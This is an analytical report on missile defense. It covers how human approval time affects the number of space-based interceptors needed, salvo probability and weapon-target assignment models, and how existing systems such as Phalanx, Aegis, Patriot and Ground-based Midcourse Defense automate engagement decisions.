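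The deadline also depends on what the defender wants to protect, because a missile can stop its engines earlier and still reach a nearer target. A 165-second deadline leaves Alaska and the northern parts of the East Coast, West Coast and Midwest unprotected. Protecting northern cities in the lower 48 states shortens the available time by 10 seconds, and protecting Alaska shortens it by 20.

### What 30 seconds costs in satellites

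The later an interceptor is fired from land or sea, the closer it must be to the missile at launch. According to the American Physical Society, 30 seconds of decision time cuts the radius of the area from which a very fast 5 km/s interceptor could reach North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 by about 135 km. That leaves no safe place to station the interceptor, even if North Korean air defenses reach only 100 km out to sea. Interceptors in orbit avoid this problem because they can pass directly over the launch site. But each one circles the Earth, so most are out of reach at any given moment, which specialists call the absentee problem.

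To have one interceptor always within reach, the defender needs enough of them to cover the whole band of the Earth beneath their orbits. Each covers a circle whose radius is its reach, r. The area of the circle grows with r², so the number of interceptors, N, falls in the same proportion:

N ∝ 1/r²

If an interceptor's reach is proportional to its flight time, cutting that time from 120 to 90 seconds multiplies the number of orbiting interceptors needed by (120/90)², or about 1.8. In the American Physical Society's fuller calculation, defending against one Hwasong-18 takes at least 1,600 interceptors if the system fires automatically and at least 3,600, or 2.25 times as many, if it allows 30 seconds for a decision.

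Much of the difference arises because an interceptor does not start at full speed. If it accelerates at a steady rate a to a final speed v, its reach after t seconds is

r = v(t − v/2a)

The American Physical Society assumes an interceptor that accelerates at 10 g to 4 km/s. It takes 41 seconds to reach full speed, which loses the equivalent of about 20 seconds of flight at that speed. It therefore travels about 400 km in 120 seconds and 280 km in 90. Accounting for acceleration raises the factor from 1.8 to just over 2. The table starts from the society's figure of 1,600 and applies both rules.

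| Decision time | Interceptor's flight time | Interceptors needed, simple rule | Interceptors needed, with time to accelerate | American Physical Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120 s | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 15 s | 105 s | 2,100 | 2,200 | |
| 30 s | 90 s | 2,800 | 3,300 | 3,600 |
| 60 s | 60 s | 6,400 | 10,100 | |

The interceptor must also drop from its orbit to the missile's altitude, and the drop takes up a larger share of a short flight. A drop of about 110 km would explain the gap between 3,300 and 3,600. It also means the true number for a full minute of decision time is probably well above 10,000.

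Even the corrected rule assumes that every interceptor works and that the attacker uses no countermeasures. It also assumes that the interceptors are evenly spread, although satellites in inclined orbits bunch together near their northernmost and southernmost points. The American Physical Society says that well-chosen orbits could in principle halve the number of interceptors, but doubts that a defender could gain that much in practice, since the best intercept points depend on targets that aren't known in advance. The rule also describes the worst moment. Often more than one interceptor is in range, and one may be close. A fire-control system could calculate the deadline for each launch and give the officer whatever time remained. The size of the constellation would then set the minimum decision time, and the officer would often have more.

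Human approval adds 25 to 40 percent to the constellation needed against North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, compared with 125 percent for the solid-fuel missile. The Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds. The computers find a firing solution 65 seconds after launch, which leaves the interceptor 220 seconds to fly. A defense against one such missile needs at least 400 interceptors if it fires automatically and at least 500 if an officer has 30 seconds to decide. For a salvo of ten, the numbers are about 4,000 and 5,500. Against an opponent with only liquid-fuel missiles, cost would therefore be a weak reason to remove the officer.

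Under the physicists' cost assumptions, the 30 seconds of decision time would add $38 billion to $65 billion for each solid-fuel missile in the salvo, because it would require 2,000 extra interceptors. Each interceptor and its orbiting housing weigh about 600 kg. Hardware and launch together cost $32 million to $54 million per tonne at the National Academies' 2012 prices, so one interceptor costs $19 million to $32 million.

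Those prices may be far too high. The American Physical Society notes that a large commercial rocket already launches cargo for a ninth to a sixteenth of the assumed price, and that such reductions could make the interceptors cheaper by a factor of ten or more. But it doubts that commercial savings would carry over to a weapon that must be extremely reliable. If they did, the extra interceptors might cost $4 billion to $7 billion per missile, and a government could more easily afford to keep people in the loop.

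According to the American Physical Society's figures, a constellation of 16,000 interceptors can cover a salvo of ten solid-fuel missiles if the interceptors fire automatically, but only four if officers get 30 seconds to decide. A planner with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between keeping human approval and defending against more missiles. That choice gets harder as an opponent builds more missiles.

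### Why the estimates run from 500 to 6,000

Harrison calculates that the defender needs about 500 interceptors in orbit for each one in range. Lamb's conference abstract gives 4,000 interceptors for a single solid-fuel missile and 40,000 for a salvo of ten, close to the 3,600 and 36,000 in the American Physical Society study. In his later seminar, Lamb raised his figures to about 6,000 and 60,000. All of these calculations allow 30 seconds for a decision or identification, so the estimates differ because of other assumptions.

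| Assumption | Harrison | American Physical Society | Lamb's seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from launch to firing | 60 s | 75 s | 75 s |
| Time for the interceptor to fly | 120 s | 90 s | 45–75 s |
| Interceptor's top speed | 6 km/s | 4 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Launch sites covered | anywhere | between 45° north and 45° south | anywhere |
| Interceptors in range | one on average | at least one at all times | at least one at all times |
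| Interceptors in orbit per missile | 500 | 3,600 | 6,000 |

Differences in interceptor speed and flight time explain most of the gap between Harrison's estimate and the American Physical Society's. Both assume 10 g of acceleration, but Harrison's 6 km/s interceptor flies about 540 km in 120 seconds, while the American Physical Society's 4 km/s interceptor flies 280 km in 90 seconds. Harrison's interceptor therefore covers 3.7 times the area. With the smaller area, his estimate of 500 would rise to nearly 1,900. Harrison calls his speed "fairly aggressive" compared with other studies. The American Physical Society chose 4 km/s because an earlier study found that this speed minimized the total weight in orbit, since faster interceptors need bigger rockets.

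Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the standard of coverage. Harrison's figure of 500 provides one interceptor in range "on average," so sometimes two would be in range and sometimes none. An attacker who can track the satellites would launch when none was in range. The American Physical Society requires at least one in range at all times, and its 1,600 interceptors, each covering a circle of 400 km radius, would cover the band beneath the orbits about twice over. Harrison's constellation also covers a wider range of latitudes, which raises the number needed, because one limited to 45 degrees north would miss nearly all of Russia and much of China.

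A rough check also reproduces Lamb's higher figure. With 75 seconds of flight, a 5 km/s interceptor reaches about 250 km. Scaling the American Physical Society's constellation of 1,600 to that range and spreading it over the whole globe instead of the band gives about 5,900. Lamb's flight time is shorter because he estimates that Russia's Yars missile could strike Seattle after burning for only 150 seconds.

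Each estimate grows in proportion to the salvo, because every missile launched from the same area within about 200 seconds needs its own interceptor. After that, other interceptors have moved into range. Most defenders would also want more than one shot per missile. Harrison would fire two, which requires 1,000 interceptors in orbit for every missile. He gives a total of 200,000 for a salvo of 100 missiles, but his ratio yields 100,000. Lamb calculates that firing three interceptors at each of ten missiles would require 180,000 in orbit.

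The Congressional Budget Office's constellation has 7,800 interceptors for ten targets, or 780 per target. By the American Physical Society's numbers, 7,800 interceptors could cover four solid-fuel missiles if the system fired automatically, and only two if officers had 30 seconds to decide. The budget office must therefore have made assumptions more favorable to the defender, such as faster interceptors or slower-burning missiles. Its constellation should not count as evidence that the United States could stop ten modern missiles if a human had to decide whether to fire.

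Harrison's estimate is useful as a lower bound. The American Physical Society's is more careful but still optimistic, because it assumes perfect interceptors and leaves part of the country undefended. The studies' estimates differ less on decision time than on the number of satellites, and all of them leave a person no more than about 30 seconds to decide.

### Missiles that burn too fast even for automatic fire

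Automation removes the 30 seconds of decision time, but it cannot shorten the 45 seconds needed for detection and calculation. Lamb pointed out in a seminar that a missile from a submarine in the Arctic, Atlantic or Pacific could reach an American city after burning for only 100 seconds. If the defender fires at 75 seconds, the interceptor has 25 seconds to fly. Accelerating at 10 g for that whole time, it would cover about 30 km. Automatic fire at 45 seconds would let it reach about 140 km. With that reach, by the same scaling as before, the defender would need more than 13,000 interceptors for each missile, over eight times as many as for the Hwasong-18.

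This matters for Guetlein's stated priority because a submarine close to the coast is an obvious way to attempt a decapitation strike. Space-based boost-phase defense is weakest against that attack, whether a person or an automated system gives the order to fire.

An opponent could also build land-based missiles that burn faster. Lamb cites a 1985 congressional study that listed the Midgetman, a small American ICBM, with a burn time of 60 seconds. Against such a missile, an automatic system would have 15 seconds between its earliest shot and the end of the boost phase. If a government gave a machine engagement authority to gain half a minute, faster-burning missiles might erase that gain within a decade. Building them takes money and time, so the defense might still work for some years, or for longer against poorer opponents.

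### Where people still have time to decide

After the boost phase, time stops being the main problem for a while. Harrison estimates that a midcourse interceptor has 15 to 20 minutes to reach its target, which leaves "a lot more decision space." The square rule is rougher over such long distances, but it implies that taking 30 seconds from a 15-minute flight to decide would require only about 7 percent more orbiting interceptors. Taking two minutes would require about a third more. An officer could ask Northern Command for permission, compare the satellite and radar data, and still fire in time.

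Longer flights also reduce the number of satellites needed. Harrison calculates that about 2,000 interceptors in orbit would keep 100 within range of a midcourse target at any time, or 20 in orbit for each one in range, compared with 500 in the boost phase. But the missile may by then have released a dozen warheads along with decoys, and the defender might need ten interceptors to destroy what one could have destroyed earlier. Lamb objects that firing from orbit does not help separate warheads from decoys and only makes the system more expensive. His objection concerns whether midcourse defense works, and it does not support automatic fire, because firing sooner has no value if the target is the wrong object.

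Intercontinental gliders also have long flight times, and the one that Tracy and Wright simulated takes more than 20 minutes to cover 6,000 km. A defender whose satellites followed the glider continuously could identify it and obtain approval well before it reached the American coast. Interceptors limit the defense more than decision time does. Space-based interceptors built for use outside the atmosphere would burn up before reaching a low-flying target, so the defense would depend on interceptors near the places they protect. The Congressional Budget Office's version includes 35 new regional sites against hypersonic and cruise missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

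At such a site, the decision time depends on when the crew receives a usable track. A Patriot crew that detects a glider at 400 km or more has over two minutes to launch, enough for a person to approve the shot. If a weak echo delays detection and leaves only 10 seconds, human approval becomes impractical. The pressure to automate defense in the glide phase therefore comes mainly from gaps in tracking, which more satellites can reduce.

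The terminal phase of an ICBM lasts about 30 seconds, but this does not necessarily require fully automatic fire, because sensors should have tracked the warhead for many minutes by then. An officer can approve an engagement of that particular warhead before it re-enters the atmosphere and let the fire-control system choose when to launch. This keeps a human in the loop because an officer has approved a shot at a specific target.

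Cruise missiles leave no such opportunity if a ground radar at the site is the first to detect them, and the crew then faces the same short deadlines as a ship's crew. The case for automatic fire within Golden Dome is therefore strongest in orbit, against missiles that have just launched, and at low altitude, against missiles that appear over the horizon. Radar aircraft could give low-altitude crews several more minutes, but no sensor can add that time to the boost phase, which ends when the missile's engines stop.

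## Mathematical models of large salvos

A defense that stops nearly every missile fired singly can still fail against a salvo, because it has to succeed many times in a row. Suppose an attacker fires M missiles and the defender fires n interceptors at each. If each interceptor destroys its target with probability p, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that no missile gets through is then

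(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᴹ

With p = 0.8 and two interceptors per missile, the defender stops any given missile 96 percent of the time. The chance of stopping a whole salvo is much lower.

| Interceptors per missile | Chance of stopping all of 20 | Chance of stopping all of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 44% | 2% |
| 3 | 85% | 45% |
| 4 | 97% | 85% |

As a salvo grows from 20 missiles to 100, the defender must go from 40 interceptors to 300 to keep the probability of stopping every missile at about 44 percent.

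*A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) uses the strict standard of stopping every missile because the debate at the time was largely about weapons of mass destruction. Against conventional warheads, a commander may care more about the average number that get through, M(1 − p)ⁿ, which is four out of 100 in this example.

Checking the result of the first shot before firing again saves many interceptors. *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, by Atkinson and Kress, shows that a missile's chance of getting through depends only on the total number of interceptors the defender is prepared to fire at it. Firing two at once at each of 100 missiles uses 200 interceptors. Firing one at each missile, then a second only at the survivors, gives the same protection with about 120. Atkinson and Kress cite a cost of $2 million to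 $10 million per interceptor, so saving about 80 of them saves $160 million to $800 million. Firing one at each missile, then two at each survivor, uses about 140 interceptors and raises the chance of stopping all 100 missiles from 2 to 45 percent.

These savings assume that the defender always knows whether a shot worked. Atkinson and Kress also assume that the missiles arrive one at a time, which leaves more opportunity for second shots than a salvo would.

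### When shots fail together

The formula assumes that shots fail independently, but a single fault can spoil every shot at a target. Wilkening's examples include losing track of the missile, mistaking a warhead for a decoy, and failing to send tracking data to the interceptors. He puts such faults in a separate factor, so that the chance of destroying one missile becomes

K = P(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

where P is the chance that no shared fault occurs. Extra interceptors cannot raise K above P. If P is 0.95 for each missile, even a defender with unlimited interceptors stops all of a 20-missile salvo only 36 percent of the time.

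Interceptors of the same design may also share a weakness. In the extreme case, two interceptors fired at the same missile always succeed or fail together, so the second adds nothing. The chance of stopping all 20 missiles then falls from 44 percent to 1 percent.

The assumption that shots are independent also matters for the American midcourse system. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) infers from an official statement that the system's claimed effectiveness, in the "high 90s," relied on firing four interceptors per target and held for up to seven missiles at once. Four independent interceptors that each work 58 percent of the time would reach 97 percent effectiveness, but if one hidden flaw affects all four, the system does no better than 58 percent.

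Estimates of p can also be badly wrong. Wilkening reports that designers expected 0.80 to 0.85 for new interceptors, while the Patriots used in the 1991 Gulf War apparently achieved 0.09 to 0.25 or less. Poorly built Iraqi missiles broke up and swerved in flight, which nobody had planned for. At p = 0.25, firing four interceptors at each missile would stop an entire 20-missile salvo less than 0.1 percent of the time.

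### Salvo equations for ships

Warships shoot back, and each ship lost weakens the defense of the rest. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, describes this with a pair of equations, which he later published in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). When fleets A and B fire at each other, B loses

ΔB = (αA − b₃B)/b₁

ships. A and B are the numbers of ships, α is the number of well-aimed missiles that each A ship fires, b₃ is the number that each B ship can stop, and b₁ is the number of hits that puts a B ship out of action. A matching equation gives A's losses. Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of ships present.

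Suppose three ships can each stop four missiles, and two hits disable a ship. A salvo of 12 does no damage, but 14 missiles disable one ship, 16 disable two and 18 disable all three, so six extra missiles are enough to disable the whole group. Losses also weaken the defense against the next attack. If 14 missiles have disabled one ship, the other two can stop only eight, and a second salvo of 12 disables both.

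Slow decisions reduce b₃. If each crew has time to authorize fire on only three missiles instead of four, three of the salvo's 12 missiles hit, which is enough to disable one ship and damage another.

Hughes meant the equations for comparing ship designs, not for predicting battles. He cites a thesis by T. R. Beall that tested simple models of this kind against historical naval battles. The models reproduced the results when Beall entered what had happened, such as which ships fired and how often they hit. Hughes argues that without that information, no model, however complex, could have predicted the outcome.

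*A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* (Armstrong, 2005) adds chance to Hughes's equations. In its example, two fleets of six ships exchange salvos. Each ship fires four accurate missiles and stops two incoming missiles on average, and two hits disable a ship. Under Hughes's equations, both fleets lose every ship. With chance included, each fleet has only a 54 percent probability of losing all its ships.

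A defense that looks adequate on average can also fail by chance. If each of the three ships in the earlier example fires five interceptors that work 80 percent of the time, together they stop 12 missiles on average. But at least one missile from a salvo of 12 still gets through about 35 percent of the time.

Armstrong's model also treats successes as independent. *A Verification Study of the Stochastic Salvo Combat Model* (2011) compared it with a simulation in 486 scenarios and found that it understated the spread of results when the attacking missiles tended to succeed or fail together. If two independent missiles each have a 50 percent chance of hitting, both hit 25 percent of the time. If they always hit or miss together, both hit 50 percent of the time and both miss 50 percent of the time, although the average is still one hit. For the same average number of hits, faults that affect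 a whole salvo therefore make both a perfect defense and a complete failure more likely than independent faults do.

### How many operators a salvo needs

For M tracks that people must judge separately, at s seconds each in a window of T seconds, the number of operators must be at least

Ms/T

Judging 20 tracks at 10 seconds each takes 200 seconds of work. With 60 seconds available, the defense needs at least four operators, since three could judge only 18 tracks. For a salvo of 100, it needs 17 operators.

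These are minimums because they leave out coordination and assume that every decision takes exactly 10 seconds. If decision times instead vary around 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 5, and four operators take five tracks each, each operator has roughly a 19 percent chance of running over 60 seconds. The chance that all four finish in time is then less than half. Adding a fifth operator raises the chance that all finish in time to almost 90 percent. The operators must also agree on who takes which track, or two of them may judge the same track while no one judges another.

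Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can model missiles arriving at a defense. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (2022) uses it to calculate the chance that missiles get through the defenses of a group of ships, from inputs that include the attacker's launch rate and the number of interception units. Operators, like launchers, can be a bottleneck.

The number of tracks that need a decision at the same time matters more than the total. Russia launched 728 drones and 13 missiles at Ukraine on one night in July 2025, according to CSIS's *The New Salvo War*. Judging all of them at 10 seconds each would take about two hours, a manageable load if many crews share it over a night.

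### Matching interceptors to missiles

The defense must also choose which interceptor to fire at which missile. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Each missile j has a value Vⱼ, which reflects how much harm it could do, and interceptor i destroys it with probability pᵢⱼ. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if interceptor i goes to missile j and 0 if it does not. The aim is to minimize the total value expected to survive:

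Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Choosing the shot with the highest chance of success first can give a poor overall result. Suppose one interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting missile A and an 80 percent chance of hitting missile B, while a second has an 80 percent chance against A and 10 percent against B. A crew that takes the 90 percent shot leaves the second interceptor for B, and on average one missile survives. Swapping the targets cuts the average to 0.4.

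A person can check every way to assign two interceptors to two missiles, but 20 interceptors and 20 missiles allow 20²⁰ assignments, or about 10²⁶. This assignment problem is NP-complete, and the computing time of every known exact method grows explosively in the worst cases as the numbers of interceptors and missiles increase.

In practice, algorithms for assigning weapons to targets have improved quickly. In the 2000s, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Its own methods solved problems with 80 of each exactly and found nearly optimal answers for 200 of each within seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, found exact solutions in seconds to problems that had taken hours, and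 handled 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. Their program starts with a few promising combinations of interceptors for each target and adds another only if it could improve the total, so it doesn't have to list every combination.

Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, ran a version of this method on an ordinary desktop processor. It took about 4 milliseconds for 20 weapons and 20 targets, half a second for 400 of each, and three minutes for 10,000 of each. An approximate method that replaces the curve in the formula with a few straight lines took 0.9 seconds for 400 of each, and its answer was less than 0.01 percent worse. Some cases remain slow. With 5,000 targets, increasing the number of weapons from 5,000 to 7,500 raised the time from 22 seconds to almost 20 minutes.

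A real defense must also revise its plan as it learns which shots worked. Calculating the best response to every possible outcome in advance is impractical for large salvos, because N targets can survive or be destroyed in 2ᴺ combinations, about a million for 20 targets and 10³⁰ for 100. Pytlak and colleagues instead solve the problem again after each round of shots, using only the targets and weapons that remain. With 400 targets, 400 weapons and three rounds, computing each new plan took under 3 seconds on average. About 40 targets survived, as many as when the defense fired everything at once, but their total value was about half as great. When 80 targets faced 20 weapons, replanning made no difference, and 62 targets survived either way.

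These tests used invented problems with known kill probabilities, and no new targets appeared partway through. A fast program will still give a bad answer if those probabilities are wrong or a track is mislabeled. Pytlak and colleagues say that how to handle uncertainty effectively in the dynamic problem is still an open issue. But a crew working by hand would face the same data errors and could not compare the options in time.

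### One approval for a whole salvo

Large salvos are therefore a strong reason to let computers assign the weapons, which does not require giving them engagement authority. *Heterogeneous Defensive Naval Weapon Assignment to Swarming Threats*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes a program that could run continuously on a general-purpose laptop and recommend assignments to a ship's operator in real time. The operator can accept the plan and order the crew to fire.

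One order to fire can cover many targets. Suppose an officer needs 20 seconds to judge a group of five tracks with the same origin, speed and heading. Twenty tracks then form four groups, which take 80 seconds to judge, so the defense needs two officers instead of four. If all 20 tracks clearly belong to one attack and the officer needs 30 seconds to judge it, one person can authorize fire against the whole salvo with half of the 60-second window left. Judging a salvo of 100 similar missiles might take hardly any longer.

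Group approval leaves less time to catch a mistake about a single track, such as an airliner labeled as a missile. If the system mislabels 1 percent of tracks independently, a group of 20 has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error, and a group of 100 has a 63 percent chance. It would be sensible for the computer to set aside doubtful tracks so that the officer could approve the clear ones first and then check the others. Checking three doubtful tracks at 10 seconds each would bring the total to 60 seconds and use the entire window, so a second officer would be useful.

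A human stays in the loop when an officer approves a fixed list of targets. If the order also covers any similar track that appears in the next ten minutes, the officer has delegated authority over targets that nobody has yet seen. Second shots are an intermediate case. An officer could authorize up to three interceptors for each listed target and let the computer decide when to fire them, so that shoot-look-shoot would still save interceptors without another request for permission.

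Commanders also need to set the values Vⱼ in advance, because a person who approves the finished plan in 30 seconds has little time to question its priorities. In the test with 80 targets and 20 weapons, the program had to leave most targets alone, and the values largely determined which ones. In a real attack, this could mean protecting an air base and leaving a town exposed.

A large number of missiles is therefore, by itself, a much weaker reason to automate authority than to automate assignment. The case for automating authority is stronger when hostile and civilian tracks are mixed and new ones keep arriving, because the officer can no longer treat them as one group. It is also strong against supersonic sea-skimmers, which leave a ship without distant sensors about 10 seconds to decide, less than the 30 seconds assumed here for a group judgment.

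## What fielded systems already do automatically

Since 1980 American warships have carried a gun that can select a target and open fire without a person approving each shot. Several missile systems can do the same in certain modes. Other systems require a person to approve every target, while computers handle most of the remaining work. Manuals and official descriptions are good evidence of what these systems can do and who is supposed to control them, but weaker evidence of how crews behave under attack.

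### How anti-ship missiles led the Navy to automate

The US Navy first faced the problem in the Second World War, when Japanese kamikaze pilots crashed their aircraft into its ships. *AEGIS*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis (Hudson, 2022), traces a series of postwar defense programs to those attacks and to early anti-ship cruise missiles. Hudson compares how fleet defense was rethought then with the rethinking that hypersonic missiles are forcing today.

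In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made Styx missiles, making it the first warship lost to guided missiles fired by other vessels. The US Navy was already developing a new air defense system for its ships. It renamed the project Aegis in December 1969 and put the first engineering model on a test ship in 1973. A smaller project produced Phalanx, a gun for stopping missiles that get past a fleet's other defenses. Phalanx went through trials aboard USS *Bigelow* in 1977 and entered production in 1978, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*.

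Two attacks in the 1980s showed that the danger was real for Western navies too. An Argentine Exocet missile fatally damaged the British destroyer *Sheffield* in 1982, and two Iraqi Exocets killed 37 sailors aboard the American frigate *Stark* in 1987. The US Navy had begun developing Phalanx and Aegis before these attacks, but the attacks gave it good reason to keep the automatic modes.

The crew of the *Stark* had left its Phalanx on standby. In 2006 a Hezbollah missile hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit*, whose crew had also left its missile defenses off. An automatic weapon removes the delay of deciding on each shot, but someone must first judge an attack likely enough to switch it on.

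### Phalanx

Phalanx combines a 20-millimeter gun and its own radars in a single mount. The search radar picks up a contact, and a computer calculates from the contact's distance, speed and course whether it threatens the ship. A second radar then tracks the contact, and the gun opens fire. This radar also tracks the outgoing rounds so that the computer can correct the aim. The computer stops the gun when it assesses that the target has been destroyed.

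According to the U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021), no other deployed close-in weapon performs this whole sequence autonomously. That is doubtful, because the Dutch-designed Goalkeeper gun does much the same on its own.

Nobody approves each Phalanx burst because the gun's short range leaves too little time. Its effective range is about 1.5 km, which a missile crosses in five seconds at 0.3 km/s and in less than two at 0.9 km/s. The officer in the earlier examples needs ten seconds to judge a track. Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and holds 1,550, so it can fire for about 21 seconds before the crew must reload.

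Once the crew has enabled automatic fire, a supervisor can in principle stop the gun but has almost no time to notice a mistake, so in practice the gun engages any fast target without human control. Newer versions give operators a larger role against slower targets. The Block 1B model has an infrared camera and control stations that let operators track and identify a target by sight before firing, according to *Last line of defense*, a page from RTX, the gun's manufacturer. The Navy added the camera to deal with small boats, helicopters and drones, which are harder than missiles to tell from harmless traffic.

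Phalanx's short range also limits the harm from a mistake. It can hit only what comes within about 1.5 km of the ship, an area of roughly 7 square kilometers. A ship's longer-range interceptors can reach 150 km or more, covering an area at least 10,000 times as large that may include airliners and friendly aircraft. A commander who lets Aegis fire automatically therefore risks far more harm than one who lets Phalanx do so.

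### Aegis and its doctrine statements

On American cruisers and destroyers, Aegis links the main radar to computers that evaluate targets and to launchers for several types of interceptor. The radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

A crew controls the automation by entering doctrine statements into the computers in advance. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training manual from around the 1990s, says these statements "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions." The system can recommend an action to the operator or engage the target itself. The manual calls Aegis the Navy's first system capable of a "fully automatic reaction" to intense air attack.

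The real statements are secret, but an invented one shows the principle. Suppose the crew tells the computer to fire on any track that is

- below 100 meters,
- faster than 250 meters per second,
- within 25 km and closing on the ship, and
- not answering the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft.

An airliner at cruising altitude fails the first condition, and a helicopter fails the second. A supersonic sea-skimming missile meets all four as soon as it crosses the horizon, but so does a friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder. The officers who wrote the statement had to decide, perhaps weeks earlier, whether the risk to such a jet was acceptable.

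They gain several seconds in return. A ship that launches at the 18-second deadline calculated earlier stops the supersonic missile 5 km away. If the computer takes 8 seconds to track and identify the missile and then fires at once, the interceptor meets it about 10 km away. Automatic fire gives the ship a safety margin for one shot, but not enough time to check whether it hit and fire again.

The Navy's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for shipboard manuals, requires them to describe what the combat system can do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation. Broadly, in manual operation people start each engagement. In semiautomatic operation the computer prepares the shot and a person gives the final order. In automatic operation the computer fires when a track satisfies the doctrine. The specification also provides for a crew to enter doctrine by hand to "adjust and select"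 the automated reactions, so a ship can fire automatically at one kind of threat while people still approve fire on everything else.

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe how ships prepare these settings. Before each deployment, a doctrine review board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission and writes "packages" for semiautomatic and fully automatic behavior. The captain can then activate whichever package suits the situation.

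Many American carriers and amphibious ships use a different network, the Ship Self-Defense System, which merges tracks from separate radars and ranks the threats. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, from a Navy training manual, explains that the network either recommends an engagement to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the missile and launches decoys by itself. Launching a decoy by mistake costs much less than firing an interceptor by mistake, so a careful commander could let the system launch decoys automatically but require approval for interceptors.

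### Patriot

The US Army's Patriot can operate in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorize the shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for more than 35 years, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*. In either mode, the operator can abort an interceptor in flight. At the speeds used earlier, an interceptor takes about 17 seconds to reach a target 30 km away, so the operator would have at most that long to abort after launch.

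Identification has a separate setting, also automatic or manual, so a crew in semi-automatic mode can approve every shot while a computer classifies tracks as hostile or not.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from the software in Safeguard, an American defense against nuclear missiles that the Army briefly deployed in the 1970s. Once someone authorized Safeguard to engage, its computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a weapon meant to fire at the edge of space during a nuclear attack. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are much easier to misidentify. Its designers included the automatic mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

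When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Early studies, including Hawley's, had found the mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. The Army changed the policy after upgrading Patriot to stop short-range ballistic missiles, because those engagements are too complex and too short for a person to control each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley says that after that war the Army came to trust the mode too much and reduced its crews' training.

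Hawley's main objection to the design is that automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement without taking it over entirely. One check is to leave the launchers on standby, so that the computer can prepare a shot but cannot fire. In automatic mode, though, an order to bring the launchers to "ready" is in effect an order to fire, and confusion over this contributed to one of two mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003.

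The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in a theater of war, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defense. As of 2017 it still kept engagement authority for every Patriot shot, according to Hawley, although joint doctrine allows commanders to give individual batteries the authority to fire on ballistic missiles. He notes that such missiles often leave too little time to request permission.

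### Iron Dome and the Army's new command system

Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, defends towns and bases mainly against short-range rockets. Its radar tracks each rocket, and a computer predicts where it will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the battery normally lets it fall. Otherwise, the computer proposes an interception. Published accounts usually describe an operator who must approve the interception within seconds, but they don't make clear whether a battery can also fire without approval.

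The operator's approval covers only part of what the system decides. Before proposing a shot, the computer sorts the rockets into those worth stopping and those to ignore, using a map of defended areas that people drew beforehand. The operator can refuse a proposed shot but may not review a rocket that the computer has wrongly predicted will land in a field.

A Patriot battery traditionally depends on one radar to detect, classify, identify and track targets and to guide interceptors, according to *FM 44-100-2*, an Army air defense handbook. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System connects many radars and launchers in one network, so a crew can fire on a track from a radar elsewhere. A disagreement between radars can reveal an error in one of them, but the operator also becomes more dependent on the software that combines their tracks.

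Republic World (2025) gives a second-hand account of an interview with Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programs. It describes plans to add artificial intelligence to the system for Golden Dome. The AI would track, identify and rank targets independently, and a person would give final authorization before launch. The account is weak evidence of how soldiers operate the current version.

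### Interceptors against long-range missiles

Crews defending the American homeland have more time to respond than those on a ship or in a Patriot battery, and their rules require more explicit approval to fire. According to the U.S. Army's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense Operations* (2019), after the crew confirms that an attack meets the engagement criteria, its director asks the "weapons release authority" for permission to fire. That authority must approve firing on each threat individually.

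The missile defense officer at Northern Command relays the approval but cannot enter it into the system. Two crew members at the same site must enter it, one to start the change from "weapons hold" to "weapons free" and one to confirm it. "Weapons free" has a narrower meaning here than in a theater of war. It permits the crew to fire on one designated target, and they need a new order for the next.

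The computer begins to build a firing solution as soon as it detects a missile that threatens the defended area. It also puts the system on alert and directs radars to look for the target. After approval, it can choose when to launch and may wait for better radar data. A plan written in advance sets how many interceptors the computer assigns to each threat, but the crew can change that number, hold interceptors in reserve or end an engagement. The Army calls this "management by exception," because the computer continues with its plan unless a person changes it.

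A person therefore approves each target (in the loop) but has a role closer to supervising the individual interceptor launches (on the loop). If the plan assigns four or five interceptors to a threat, one approval can commit about a tenth of the country's stock.

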